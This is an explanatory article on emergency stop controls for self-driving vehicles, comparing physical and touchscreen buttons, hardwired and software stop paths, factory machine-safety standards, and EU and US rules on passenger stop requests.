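# Emergency stop controls in automated vehicles: physical buttons and touchscreens

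## What is an emergency stop in a vehicle that drives itself?

An emergency stop is a function, started by a single human action, that stops a machine to avert or reduce a danger. Factory machines, escalators and trains have emergency stop controls. Ordinary cars don't, because the driver has a brake pedal. A vehicle that drives itself may have no driver or brake pedal, so its designers have to give the people inside or beside it another way to stop it. They can fit a physical control (a button, handle or lever that a person can find and feel by hand) or an on-screen control (a button drawn on a touchscreen). Whether either is adequate depends on the control itself, where the signal goes after someone uses it, and what the vehicle then does.

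### The driver's role and the missing pedal

Most of the vocabulary comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers. The document, which engineers usually call J3016, defines terms but sets no requirements. It defines an automated driving system (ADS) as the hardware and software that together can do all of the driving for a sustained period. Driving here covers steering, accelerating, braking, watching the road, planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users, but not choosing the destination.

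J3016 grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 3 the ADS drives, but a person must stay ready to take over within seconds of an alert. At Level 4 the ADS drives without human help within set limits of place and conditions, and brings the vehicle to safety by itself if it cannot go on. A driverless taxi confined to one part of a city is the standard example. At Level 5 the ADS can do all this without those limits.

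While a Level 4 ADS is switched on, every occupant is a passenger, even one sitting behind a steering wheel. SAE International defines a passenger as someone with no role in operating the vehicle. At Levels 1 to 3, the automation disengages immediately when a person requests it, but a Level 4 ADS may delay. A manufacturer may even rule out human takeover to reduce the risk of a crash. A Level 4 passenger can therefore only request a stop, unless the designers provide another way to stop the vehicle.

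J3016 also allows for vehicles built only for driverless use that have no steering wheel or pedals, or have ones that do nothing in normal operation. For emergency stops, losing the brake pedal matters more than losing the wheel. The pedal is always in the same place, so a driver can find it without looking away from the road. It pushes back against the foot, and pressing it harder makes the car brake harder. In most cars, pressing it also squeezes fluid through the brake lines to each wheel, as Jalopnik's *A Modern Production Car Is About To Debut Without A Hydraulic Braking System* explains. This direct connection lets the driver slow the car even if an onboard computer has failed, though it may take a hard push.

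Some cars no longer have that connection. The manufacturer Brembo has put a braking system without fluid into production. Nedelea, in *This New Tech Completely Changes How The Brake Pedal Works*, describes the pedal in such a car as an input device, with software controlling the braking force at each wheel. The pedal is still in the same place, and the driver presses it in the same way.

### Form, path and action

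A conventional brake pedal settles three matters at once, which the designers of an emergency stop have to settle one by one.

An emergency stop control can be a physical part that a person can feel or an image on a screen. The form affects whether someone can find the control in the dark or in smoke, whether a blind passenger can use it, and how easily a child or a stray elbow sets it off. *Passenger-Initiated Emergency Stop (PES) Behaviors* (2019), from an industry group called the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, addressed some of these points. It asked developers to consider passengers whose disabilities might keep them from activating the stop, and to give immediate feedback by either starting to slow the vehicle or making a spoken announcement. It also suggested ways to discourage misuse, including warning labels, careful placement and a control that needs two motions. A two-motion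 control is hard to reconcile with the idea that a single action triggers an emergency stop.

Emergency stops also differ in how the signal travels. In a hardwired stop, the signal travels on its own circuit and does not depend on the driving software. The alternative is a stop request, a command to the automated driving system (ADS) to stop the vehicle. The ADS then determines where and how to stop.

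The remaining choice is whether the control makes the vehicle brake immediately or keep driving until it finds a safe place to pull over.

These choices combine fairly freely, as the following examples show.

| Control | Path of the signal | Action commanded | What must work, besides the brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical button | Its own circuit to the brakes | Brake now | The circuit |
| Physical button | Message to the ADS | Brake now | The ADS |
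| Physical button | Message to the ADS | Pull over when safe | The ADS |
| On-screen button | Message to the ADS | Pull over when safe | The touchscreen, its software and the ADS |
| On-screen button | Display computer, then a separate circuit to the brakes | Brake now | The touchscreen, its software and the circuit |

The three physical buttons could look identical to a passenger, but two of them are useless if the ADS has stopped responding. Motional (2021), a robotaxi developer, wrote that it, like most developers, fits a "red button" in its vehicles, which is "a switch or other control" that ceases operation for reasons such as a safety problem. The description leaves open whether the button would still work if the driving computer froze, and whether the vehicle would stop where it was or pull over to the kerb.

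There are two limits on how these options can be combined. First, an on-screen button always depends on software, because the touchscreen has to register a touch and a program has to match its position to the button before any signal can leave the display. Engineers can keep everything after that point separate from the ADS, so that the stop still works if the driving software fails, but it will not work if the display freezes. Second, pulling over requires the ADS, or a backup computer that can do part of its work, to detect traffic and steer to the roadside. A simple circuit can only apply the brakes, so designers who want a stop that is independent of all driving software have to accept one that cannot pull over. Machine-safety standards, which originated in factories, generally assume that a machine is safe once it stands still.

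### Where the vehicle comes to rest

A stationary car in a traffic lane is a hazard, so regulators have paid close attention to where vehicles stop. Their central term is the minimal risk manoeuvre, in which an ADS brings the vehicle to a standstill in the safest place it can reach. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the European Union, describes it as a manoeuvre "aimed at minimising risks in traffic" and calls the stable, stopped state at the end a minimal risk condition. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules but left both definitions unchanged.

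In such a manoeuvre, the vehicle may stop in its current lane, or it may pull over, leaving the moving traffic to stop on the shoulder, at the kerb or in a parking space. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024) divides lane stops into a "straight stop" and an "in-lane stop". The names suggest that the vehicle brakes straight ahead in the first and keeps steering to follow the lane in the second. On a bend, a vehicle that brakes without steering could leave its side of the road. ISO has assigned the road shoulder stop, the formal counterpart of pulling over, to a second part of the standard.

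Stopping in the lane is sometimes the right choice. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) prefers parking outside the traffic but lists cases where that is impossible or unwise: a broken axle, a flooded road, a sudden white-out, or a queue so slow that the backup battery would run down before the vehicle reached the edge of the road. There is less agreement on whether a lane stop counts as "minimal risk" when the only obstacle to leaving the lane is a limitation of the ADS. J3016 allows it. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) published an objection with three examples. If a driveshaft snaps in heavy traffic, or a blizzard blocks a narrow road, no driver, human or automated, could do better than stop in the lane. But if a collision with a deer destroys the sensors, and the ADS stops in the lane because it can no longer detect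 whether the way to the shoulder is clear, an otherwise sound vehicle is standing in traffic because its driver has failed. The objection proposes separating the condition that the ADS can attain from the condition that one should expect, given the vehicle and the road. Without that distinction, according to the objection, any system that manages to stop somehow would count as Level 4.

The same objection applies to stop requests. When a passenger asks an automated driving system to stop, the kind of stop depends on what the system can do at that moment, and the event that frightened the passenger may also have damaged the sensors.

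J3016 uses the term "failure mitigation strategy" for a function that is supposed to bring the vehicle automatically to a controlled stop in its path when a failure or an outside event leaves the ADS unable to control the vehicle at all. SAE International classes this as a function of the vehicle, not of the ADS, so the standard already includes the principle that a vehicle may need a way to stop without its driving system. A hardwired stop applies the same principle to a stop that a person starts.

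It is less clear whether a stop requested by a passenger counts as a minimal risk condition. The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium held that it did not under the 2018 edition of J3016, because nothing had failed. The 2021 edition's list of what a Level 4 ADS does includes transitioning to a minimal risk condition when a user requests it. The distinction matters because a vehicle that can stop itself after a fault may still give passengers no way to request a stop.

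The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended, as a compromise, that a vehicle receiving an emergency stop request look for an immediately available place outside the active lanes and, if there is none, make a controlled stop in its lane. It might then switch on its hazard lights and remain stopped until the fleet operator authorises it to move. This response assumes that the automated driving system can still detect its surroundings.

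### The people who may need to stop it

The passenger is the obvious person to use an emergency stop, but also the user about whom designers can assume least. Passengers may be children or tourists on their first ride, and may be asleep, drunk or belted into the back seat. They know what is happening in the cabin and can see some of the road, but they have little idea of what the ADS has detected or is about to do. They may not be able to tell whether a hard swerve is a fault or an appropriate response to a cyclist. They may also have very little time to act. At 50 km/h, a vehicle travels about 14 metres in each second a passenger spends looking for the button.

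A safety operator is a company employee in the vehicle whose job is to watch the ADS and intervene. Safety operators are trained, know where the control is and can keep a hand near it, so a control that works for them may not suit the public. Some employees on board have more limited powers. Under the European Commission's rules, an "on-board operator" may ask the ADS to start a minimal risk manoeuvre but may not drive. Once the vehicle has stopped, the operator may also ask it to move to a better spot nearby at no more than 6 km/h.

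Remote support staff are company employees who can see, speak to or instruct the vehicle from elsewhere. They may know the fleet and the city far better than the passenger does, but they see only what the cameras show, cannot smell smoke, and depend on a radio link for everything they do. SAE International describes remote assistance as a response to events, given while the ADS continues to do all the driving, so staff may not be watching when trouble starts. J3016 classifies remote driving, in which a distant person steers and brakes, as a separate activity, and many remote staff cannot do it.

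A firefighter or police officer is usually outside the vehicle, responding to a wider emergency that the passenger may not know about. If the doors are locked, they cannot reach a physical button or touchscreen in the cabin. An officer can wave or shout, but under J3016 an officer with a loudspeaker only creates conditions for the ADS to sense, and the ADS still controls whether the vehicle stops. If the vehicle is already stopped, responders need to be certain that it will not move while they are working in front of it.

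### Their reasons for stopping it

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's examples of emergencies are a fire in the cabin, violence between passengers, and an outside danger such as an earthquake or a collapsed bridge. Illness and dangerous driving by the ADS also belong on the list.

Different emergencies call for somewhat different stops. In a fire, people need to get out quickly, preferably away from moving traffic. Someone fleeing an attacker needs the doors to open and would be better off near other people. If a passenger is sick, stopping immediately may be the wrong choice. When the Stanford Center for Internet and Society ranked possible stopping places, it included the front of a hospital emergency department. If a bridge ahead has collapsed, braking immediately may be the only option.

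In all of these cases the ADS may be working well. It cannot detect smoke or recognise a stroke, and it may have no information about the bridge, but once someone tells it to stop, it can still detect traffic, steer and choose a sensible place to stop. Sending the request through the driving software therefore has little downside and produces a better stop.

That reasoning fails when the ADS is itself doing something dangerous, such as driving towards a pedestrian it has not detected or down the wrong side of the road, because the stop request goes to the system that may be at fault. An ADS that has misidentified an oncoming lane as its own may look for the roadside in the wrong place, and one that has frozen may not respond at all. This is the only case in which the ADS itself is suspect, so it is where a stop that works through a separate path is most useful.

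The vehicle cannot determine from a button press alone which of these situations it is in. The consortium suggested that cabin sensors, with an audio or video link to fleet staff, might help detect a danger inside. They would help less when a passenger sees the vehicle make a mistake a second before a crash. Designers who provide a single control must decide in advance whether to assume that the passenger can trust the ADS.

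## Why do machine-safety rules insist on a separate hardware stop?

Designers of factory machines face the same decision, and their standards assume that the machine itself may be at fault. Under the definition in ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015), an emergency can arise during normal operation or from a malfunction of any part of the machine. The emergency stop has to work in both cases, so its designer cannot simply rely on the controller that runs the machine.

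The standard ISO 13850 covers the emergency stop function, which is what a machine must do when someone triggers the stop, whether it runs on electricity, compressed air or oil pressure. Two companion standards come from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), ISO's counterpart for electrical engineering. IEC 60204-1 covers the electrical equipment of machines, and IEC 60947-5-5 covers the emergency stop switch.

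The 2015 edition of ISO's standard is still current, though ISO opened a periodic review of it in October 2025. IEC (2026) sells the 2016 edition of IEC 60204-1 with a 2021 amendment, which CENELEC's *EN 60204-1:2018/A1:2025* (2025) added to the European version. IEC's switch standard, *Low-voltage switchgear and controlgear* (2026), replaced a 1997 edition in February 2026.

The emergency stop ranks low among a machine's defences. ISO classes it as a "complementary protective measure" and forbids designers to use it in place of guards or other safety functions. In Control Design's *What are the different acceptable types of e-stop devices?* (2024), staff of the sensor manufacturer Sick quote an American standard's explanation that a stop someone has to press "neither detects nor prevents exposure to a hazard". By the same principle, a stop button in a driverless taxi would not make up for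 an ADS that drives badly.

### What a press has to do

A single human action must trigger the emergency stop, because frightened people can miss a second step or overlook a confirmation box. ISO also requires a design in which nobody has to consider the consequences before pressing, because hesitation delays the stop. This is usually achievable in a workshop, where a needless stop may do no worse than spoil some work. A passenger in the fast lane of a motorway has better reason to hesitate, so a vehicle designer could meet the requirement only by making every stop that the button can trigger safe enough to choose without thinking.

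The stop must also be available at all times and override every other function in every operating mode. Without that priority, an automatic cycle or a maintenance program could keep a machine moving after someone pressed the button. The one exception ISO makes is that the stop must not disable other protective functions, such as releasing a trapped person or putting out a fire. The door release would be an obvious equivalent in a vehicle.

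Colour, shape and position guard against a different failure, where a person needs the control but cannot find or recognise it. IDEC's *ISO13850*, a guide from a Japanese switch manufacturer, quotes the relevant clauses. The part pressed by hand must be red, and any background must be yellow as far as practicable. Designers should leave off words and symbols because, IDEC explains, factory workers may speak different languages, and someone who cannot read a label may pause before pressing. A hand-operated stop should be between 0.6 and 1.7 metres above the floor. Each operator's position normally needs one, and more may be needed elsewhere, such as at entrances and exits, depending on the risk assessment.

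The mushroom-shaped button is optional. The current edition of the ISO standard allows any button that a palm can easily press, as well as wires, ropes, bars, handles and uncovered foot pedals, according to an IDEC contributor to Control Design. All of these are easy to knock by accident. ISO prefers that designers prevent this by choosing a good location, and it accepts a protective collar only where other measures are not feasible.

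After someone presses the emergency stop, the machine must stay stopped until someone deliberately resets the button. Otherwise it could start again as soon as the person let go, perhaps to pull a colleague clear. Resetting must only permit a restart, which takes a separate command. If resetting restarted the machine, someone releasing the button on the far side could injure a mechanic they couldn't see, whose arm was still in the machinery. On the road, the person at risk would be a firefighter working in front of a stationary vehicle. ISO also has manufacturers tell users to inspect the machine and find out why someone pressed the button before they release it.

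### Inside the switch

The requirement for electrical contacts most clearly distinguishes a switch from a screen. In a typical emergency stop circuit, current flows through closed contacts in the button, and pressing the button pulls them apart. The machine can run only while the current flows, so a cut wire or a loose plug also stops it. The button can fail if the contacts don't open, either because a surge has welded them together or because the spring that should separate them has broken.

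The contacts must therefore have direct opening action. Under the definition that IEC circulated with its 2024 draft of the switch standard, this means that the button's movement directly separates the contacts, through parts that do not depend on springs. The force of the hand is transmitted to the contacts and can break a light weld.

The same draft describes a trigger mechanism, which makes the button latch at the exact point in its travel where it generates the stop signal. Without one, a partial press might interrupt the circuit only for a moment, or leave the button stuck down with the machine still running. In Control Design's *Standards guide the use of e-stops* (2023), Reinhard Kalla of the switch manufacturer EAO describes the rule: the button must not latch without opening the contact, or open the contact without latching. Under the 2026 edition, manufacturers test their switches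 with hammer blows, shock, vibration, repeated operation and electrical interference.

A button cannot stop a machine if the relay behind it has failed, so ISO also sets a minimum reliability for everything between the button and the power. The clause, which IDEC quotes, requires at least performance level c under the control-system standard ISO 13849-1, or safety integrity level 1 (SIL 1) under IEC 62061. Level c, the middle of five levels, means that the safety function has fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours of operation on average, and SIL 1 means fewer than ten. These requirements are modest, which fits the stop's role as a back-up, but a risk assessment can lead to a stricter requirement.

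### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1 divides stops into three categories by what happens to the power that moves the machine. The motor manufacturer JVL reproduces the definitions in a manual, and the sensor manufacturer Leuze gives the same three from a 2019 edition.

| Category | How the machine stops | Power to the moving parts afterwards | Allowed as an emergency stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power goes off immediately, and the machine stops without control | Off | Yes |
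| 1 | The machine uses its power to make a controlled stop | Off, once the machine stands still | Yes |
| 2 | The machine uses its power to make a controlled stop | On | No |

The designer chooses between categories 0 and 1 after a risk assessment. Cutting the power is enough to stop a small bench drill. A heavy rotor would coast for a long time in a category 0 stop unless a brake engaged, so it may be safer to let the motor slow it down and then cut the power. Category 2 suits a robot arm that has to hold its position between tasks. A category 2 stop does not qualify as an emergency stop because the arm still has power and a faulty controller could move it again.

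Category 0 suits road vehicles poorly because a car that loses all power at speed keeps rolling and may lose its power steering. Categories 1 and 2 are more informative. The stop that the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium recommended resembles category 2, since the ADS still controls a vehicle that can drive off. Factory rules would treat it as an ordinary stop. To qualify as category 1, the vehicle would have to disconnect its drive motors after stopping and keep them disconnected until someone reset the control.

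### Touchscreens, radio links and programmable controllers

Under machine-safety standards, a touchscreen cannot serve as the emergency stop device. IEC's switch standard covers only devices with a mechanical latch, which a touchscreen lacks. A touchscreen also lacks direct opening action, meaning that pressing it does not physically force electrical contacts apart. Specialists from Sick (Control Design, 2024) and Schneider Electric (Control Design, 2023) reject touchscreens for this reason. Sick's specialists add that a screen can lose power or be reprogrammed, so it cannot meet the requirement to be available at all times.

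NFPA 79, the US electrical standard for industrial machinery, does not allow an emergency stop to be a flat switch or a graphic drawn by software. A draft revision from the National Fire Protection Association (NFPA, 2025) keeps the ban but rewords it to refer to "graphical user interfaces". The draft also widens the definition of that term, which had covered only colour displays, to include monochrome ones.

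Some contributors to Control Design are less categorical. Rebecca Stephenson of the engineering firm Gray Solutions thinks touchscreen stops are technically feasible, with compliance depending on reliability, visibility and ease of use. Luiz Shida of IDEC notes that ISO 13850 does not specify whether a person must operate the stop device directly. He concludes that a touch panel may not replace a required stop but could serve as an additional way to trigger one. Most of the people giving these opinions work for companies that sell physical switches, which is a reason for some caution, but the NFPA's wording and the requirement for direct opening action do not depend on their opinions. Shida's reading also fits the standards, which regulate the stop that a machine must have and leave designers free to add others.

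A person may also pick up a portable control unit without knowing whether it is connected. On some units, the emergency stop button glows red when it is active and loses its colour when it is not. IFA's *Use of illumination to differentiate between active and inactive emergency stop devices* (2019), a position paper from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes how this light can mislead. In an emergency, someone may press an inactive button because its light is still on, or may not try an active one because its light has failed. European certification bodies regard the second failure as less hazardous.

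IFA treats the light as a safety function. On a fixed installation, the system that monitors the light must be as reliable as the stop itself, and a fault in the light must trigger a stop. The red must also remain recognisable in direct sunlight from up to about 5 metres away, over a service life of 20 years. A frozen display that still shows a red stop button presents the first of IFA's hazards, a control that looks active but does not work.

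Machine-safety rules allow wireless stops more readily than touchscreen ones. Wireless controls let crane operators, for example, move to wherever they have the best view, as Michael Warren of the automation company Omron notes in Control Design. According to Sick's staff, IEC 60204-1 requires a wireless control system to monitor its link and warn the operator when the signal weakens. If the link fails for longer than a set time, the machine must stop by itself. A separate standard, IEC 62745, covers such systems (IEC, 2017). ISO 13850 also requires at least one emergency stop to be available on the machine itself at all times, so a wireless stop cannot be the only one. A driverless taxi would not meet this requirement if its only independent stop were operated by remote support.

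The current rules require a physical stop device for the user to operate, and at least one such device must be fixed to the machine. Between the device and the motor, software may carry the signal if it reaches the required reliability. An earlier edition of ISO 13849-1 (ISO, 2015) lists programmable controllers beside relays and valves as parts from which designers may build safety functions. For embedded software at the highest performance level, it refers them to the software part of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Until 2005, IEC 60204-1 was stricter. It required hardwired electromechanical parts for a category 0 emergency stop and did not let the stop depend on electronic logic or a data network.

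### EU law and its limits

In the European Union, the Machinery Directive (2006/42/EC) gives these standards legal weight. It requires machines to have at least one emergency stop device, unless a stop would not reduce the risk or the machine is hand-held or hand-guided. The devices must be clearly identifiable and visible, quickly accessible, and able to stop the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating further risks. Manufacturers that follow the standards the EU has listed for this purpose can presume that they meet the corresponding legal requirements.

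The European Commission's *Emergency Stop Devices (MD Annex I 1.2.4.3)* (2014), a paper from its Machinery Working Group, applies these requirements to designs on the market. One of them, the flap stop, is a hinged yellow cover with a red mushroom-shaped button on the front. It sits over a machine's ordinary start and stop buttons, and pushing the red button presses the flap against the ordinary stop button underneath. Although the flap stop has the right colour and shape, the Commission rejected it because a user can leave the flap open, which makes the emergency stop unavailable.

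The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) will replace the Directive on 20 January 2027, as the Northern Ireland Assembly's review of the law confirms. It keeps the emergency stop requirement, in Annex III, and covers software more fully. CECheck's compliance guide *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains that safety software sold separately now counts as a safety component and needs its own CE marking. An amendment in force since July 2026 also moves the main technical requirements for high-risk AI in machinery into the Regulation, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). EU law therefore increasingly provides for software that performs safety functions, while still requiring a physical stop.

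Few of these rules apply to manufacturers of driverless taxis. CECheck lists motor vehicles among the exclusions from the Regulation, and the Directive also excludes them, because separate laws on vehicle approval apply. Machinery mounted on a vehicle, such as a loading crane on a lorry, remains covered. ISO has a different standard, ISO 22737, for low-speed automated driving on fixed routes. A developer that puts a red button on a yellow background in a robotaxi is generally choosing to follow a factory convention. Passengers who recognise the button may expect it to work as it would in a factory, stopping the vehicle immediately and overriding everything else, even if it only sends the ADS a request to pull over.

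### The independence argument

The engineering reason for a separate stop applies to vehicles whatever the law requires. If one controller both runs a machine and handles its stop button, the button works while the controller works properly, but people seldom need it then. If the controller freezes while the machine is moving, pressing the button only sends a signal to the frozen controller. Such a stop may look very reliable over a year of routine tests, but it fails when the controller causes the emergency.

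The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine of the 1980s, is a well-known example of the danger of relying on software alone for safety. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware circuits that prevented the beam from firing at dangerous settings. The manufacturer left these out of the Therac-25 and relied on software instead. Between 1985 and 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and several died. Investigators later found one of the same software errors in the Therac-20, where the hardware circuits had prevented any injury. Unlike stop buttons, these circuits acted automatically, but they protected patients because the software's errors did not affect them.

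The case for an independent stop depends partly on how automated vehicles fail and partly on the action that the control commands. The case is weaker for faults that leave the ADS able to respond to commands. An ADS that has failed to detect a pedestrian, for example, may still brake normally when told to, so a passenger's press could work even though it passes through the faulty system. A request to pull over is less dependable because it also relies on the system to assess what is safe.

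### What a second path adds

A second path can make a stop more reliable, but most of that benefit is easily lost. In an example with invented numbers, the signal from an on-screen stop passes through five parts in turn: the touch sensor, the display computer, the vehicle's data network, the driving computer and the brake controller. Each part works 99.9% of the time. All five have to work, so the chance of success is 0.999⁵, or about 0.995, and the stop fails about 5 times in every 1,000 presses.

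A second, hardwired stop might apply the brakes through its own unit and fail once in 1,000 presses. If the two paths are fully independent, the chance that both fail is 0.005 × 0.001, or 5 in a million. Together, two fairly ordinary paths fail a thousand times less often than the first alone.

In practice, the two stops are rarely fully independent. One battery may supply both, or both sets of wires may run through a connector that lets in water. Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault or event that disables two supposedly separate safeguards. Suppose that 5% of the hardwired stop's failures have a cause that also disables the on-screen stop. The chance of such a shared failure is 0.05 × 0.001, or 50 in a million. The chance that both stops fail for unrelated reasons is about 5 in a million, so the total is about 55 in a million, eleven times the figure for full independence.

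| Arrangement (all figures invented) | Failures per million presses |
|---|---|
| On-screen stop alone | About 5,000 |
| With a hardwired stop, fully independent | About 5 |
| With a hardwired stop, 5% of its failures shared | About 55 |
| As above, but with an on-screen stop ten times as reliable | About 50 |
| With a hardwired stop, 1% of its failures shared | About 15 |
| With a hardwired stop that uses the same brake controller | At least 1,000 |

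Once the paths share a cause of failure, better parts make little difference. Improving the on-screen stop tenfold prevents only about 5 failures in a million, while separating the two paths more thoroughly prevents 40. The last row matters most for modern cars. A button may have its own wire to the brake controller, but if the on-screen stop uses the same controller, both stops fail when it does. In a car with no fluid connection between the pedal and the wheels, every stop command has to go through an electronic brake unit, so a fully separate path needs a second unit or another way of braking.

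These figures also hold only if emergencies are unrelated to the state of the vehicle's computers. Suppose instead that the driving computer has frozen in one emergency out of ten. The on-screen stop then fails in all of those emergencies and a few others, so its failure rate rises from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 10. Adding the fully independent hardwired stop lowers the rate to about 1 in 10,000. The benefit of the separate path therefore depends heavily on the share of emergencies that involve a computer fault, and it is far smaller if nearly all presses come from passengers who are ill or frightened by something outside.

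### The case for software

This argument calls for a stop path that does not fail together with the driving software. An advocate of software can accept that and still deny that the stop needs its own wire, because engineers can build such a path out of processors. IEC 61508 sets out how to do so for electronic safety systems in general, with four levels from SIL 1 to SIL 4. ISO 26262 adapts the approach to road vehicles and grades safety functions from A to D. Its hardware target for level D is less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, about 300 times stricter than the highest failure rate allowed at performance level c.

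Such targets apply to hardware, which fails at random. Software does not wear out, and its errors are present from the start, so nobody can derive a trustworthy failure rate from its parts. The standards instead regulate how developers work. Developers have to trace each piece of code to a safety requirement, use only safer programming practices and test the code thoroughly. At the higher levels, people independent of the project have to assess the result. Certification is evidence of careful work, but a certified program can still contain an error.

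One technique for handling faults while the vehicle is running is a duplicated processor, in which two cores carry out the same instructions and a circuit checks that their results agree. If one core develops a fault, the results differ and the system switches to a safe state. The comparison cannot detect an error in the program, because both cores compute the same wrong answer. The first Ariane 5 rocket was lost in 1996 for a related reason. Its main and back-up guidance units ran the same software, and both shut down within a fraction of a second when a number exceeded the range the software could handle.

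A watchdog timer detects when a program has frozen. The program must reset the timer at regular intervals, and if it misses one, the timer restarts the processor or puts the system into a safe state. The timer needs its own clock, or the fault that stops the program may stop the timer too. The timer can also miss a partial failure if the routine that resets it keeps running while another part of the program has hung.

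A heartbeat signal extends this check from one computer to another. The stop control sends the brake controller a short message at a fixed rate, usually with a counter so that the brake controller can detect an old message repeated by mistake. If the messages stop arriving, the brake controller treats their absence as a stop command. Using invented figures again, if a message were sent every 50 milliseconds and the limit were three missed messages, the vehicle would begin to react after 0.15 seconds. At 50 km/h, it would have travelled about 2 metres by then.

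A monitored software path has one advantage over a simple switch. Passengers may not touch an emergency stop for months, and some faults, such as a short circuit that bypasses the contacts, stay hidden until somebody presses the button and nothing happens. In Control Design, Stephenson recommends routine tests for every type of emergency stop. The software path's heartbeat signal in effect tests the link many times a second. Designers of hardware stops often get a similar benefit by running two circuits through the same button and having a safety relay check that they agree.

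An ordinary infotainment screen has few of these protections. Manufacturers usually develop infotainment systems to normal quality standards, without a safety level. The computer runs maps, music and video on a general-purpose operating system that does not guarantee how quickly it will respond to a touch. One touch sensor typically feeds one processor, so the system has no second result to compare with the first. If the screen freezes, a watchdog may restart it, but the vehicle keeps driving during the restart. Software updates are frequent, and each one could affect the stop button and would require new safety evidence.

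Designers could give a touchscreen a small certified processor, separate from the entertainment software, that draws the stop button, reads the touch sensor and sends a heartbeat signal to the brakes. To be as safe as a switch with closed contacts, though, the vehicle would have to stop whenever the heartbeat ceased, so any fault in the screen or its processor could leave a taxi standing in traffic. Designers could instead let the vehicle finish its trip, but the passengers would have no working stop until it ended. A broken wire in a hardwired stop forces the same choice, but this should happen less often because a pair of contacts and a cable have far fewer ways to fail than a touchscreen.

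## What does the law require of driverless vehicles?

Regulators generally don't require vehicles that drive themselves to have a red stop button like those on factory machines. The European Union requires a way for passengers to request a stop but lets the manufacturer choose its form. US federal law still requires a physical brake control, the driver's pedal. But in June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets US vehicle safety standards, proposed dropping that requirement for vehicles that no human will ever drive. None of the rules in this table expressly requires a stop that works independently of the automated driving system (ADS).

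| Rule | Stop control required | Must it be physical? | Must it be independent of the ADS? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for driverless vehicles | A means for occupants to request a minimal risk manoeuvre | No | No |
| EU tests for automated valet parking | Override or deactivation from outside and inside the vehicle | Not specified outside; driving equipment or controls inside | Not specified |
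| US brake standard in force | A foot-operated brake for the driver | Yes | Not addressed |
| US brake standard as proposed, for vehicles without driving controls | None for passengers | No | No |
| California Vehicle Code | A mechanism to disengage the technology, easily accessible to the operator | No | No |
| German Road Traffic Act | Deactivation by a technical supervisor | No | No |

### The European Union

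In the European Union, a national authority must approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. For driverless vehicles, the authority applies the European Commission's 2022 regulation. Point 6.3 of the performance requirements in Annex II requires the automated driving system to give occupants "means to request a minimal risk manoeuvre", but it doesn't specify a shape, colour, position or response time.

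A physical button and an on-screen button both count as "means", and a voice command might too. Point 5.1 requires the manoeuvre to end in the safest possible place, so a hardwired button that only applied the brakes would probably not satisfy point 6.3 by itself. A manufacturer could add such a button, but the compulsory control is the stop request, which is the opposite of the priority in factory rules.

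Point 5.1 also requires the ADS to aim for a deceleration of no more than 4.0 metres per second squared (m/s²), unless the ADS or the vehicle has suffered a severe failure. At that rate, a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h has a braking distance of about 24 metres and takes about 3.5 seconds to stop. A driver braking as hard as a dry road allows, at roughly 8 m/s², needs about 12 metres.

A passenger who sees the vehicle heading for a pedestrian therefore cannot rely on a stop request to trigger full braking. The ADS must also brake hard or swerve whenever it detects a risk of collision, but this does not help if it has failed to detect the pedestrian.

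Point 1.3.2 sets stricter acceleration limits for vehicles such as shuttle buses, in which people may stand or ride without seat belts. Unless a specific traffic rule applies, the combined horizontal acceleration from braking and cornering must not exceed 2.4 m/s² or change faster than 5 m/s³. At 2.4 m/s², a shuttle travelling at 50 km/h needs about 40 metres to stop. If cornering already produces a sideways acceleration of 1.5 m/s², only about 1.9 m/s² remains for braking, since the two accelerations act at right angles. The regulation allows vehicles to exceed these limits when an emergency justifies it, but a harder stop may throw standing passengers to the floor.

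The regulation also requires that passengers be able to leave a stationary vehicle through either the doors or an emergency exit. In an emergency, automatic doors must unlock by themselves when it is safe.

The rule on moving again after a stop is looser than the factory requirement for a manual reset. Under point 5.3, a driverless vehicle may move once the cause of the stop is gone, and the ADS may confirm this through its own self-checks, without a human operator. If a passenger requested the stop because of a mistake the ADS had not detected, the self-checks may not detect it either.

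The regulation is more specific about calling for help than about the stop control. If the manufacturer's safety concept relies on remote support, occupants must be able to reach the staff through an audiovisual link with unambiguous signs. The regulation gives the international emergency telephone symbol as an example but names no symbol for the stop control. Remote staff must also be able to see inside and around the vehicle and open its powered doors.

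Point 9.1 also lists the events that a vehicle must record, including messages to and from remote staff and the start of a minimal risk manoeuvre, but not a passenger's request to stop. If the ADS acts on a request, the record will show the manoeuvre and, "as appropriate", the reason for it. If the ADS ignores the request, there may be no record of it, and an investigator could be unable to tell whether the control failed or nobody used it.

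An approval authority could still press a manufacturer to provide an independent stop. Manufacturers must show that they have given acceptable consideration to safety when parts fail, and explain how the design keeps the vehicle safe under fault conditions. An authority might object to a design that leaves passengers no way to stop the vehicle if its ADS freezes, but another authority could judge the same design differently.

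The European Commission's 2026 amendment left Annex II unchanged, so point 6.3 still applies. The amendment added Annex V for automated valet parking, in which a car drives itself to and from a parking space at up to 30 km/h. In one approval test, someone outside the moving vehicle overrides or deactivates the system. In another, a person inside intervenes through the driving equipment or controls. Even then, the vehicle only has to respond according to the strategy the manufacturer has declared, which leaves the manufacturer some discretion.

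The Commission added these requirements so that it could start lifting the limit of 1,500 registrations per year for each type of driverless vehicle. It is starting with valet parking, where speeds are very low.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button "or a similar procedure" that brings it to a halt in a safe state. The article does not apply directly to type-approved vehicles, which the Act leaves to vehicle law. The Act only requires the Commission to take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Even if the article did apply, the words "similar procedure" would allow an on-screen control.

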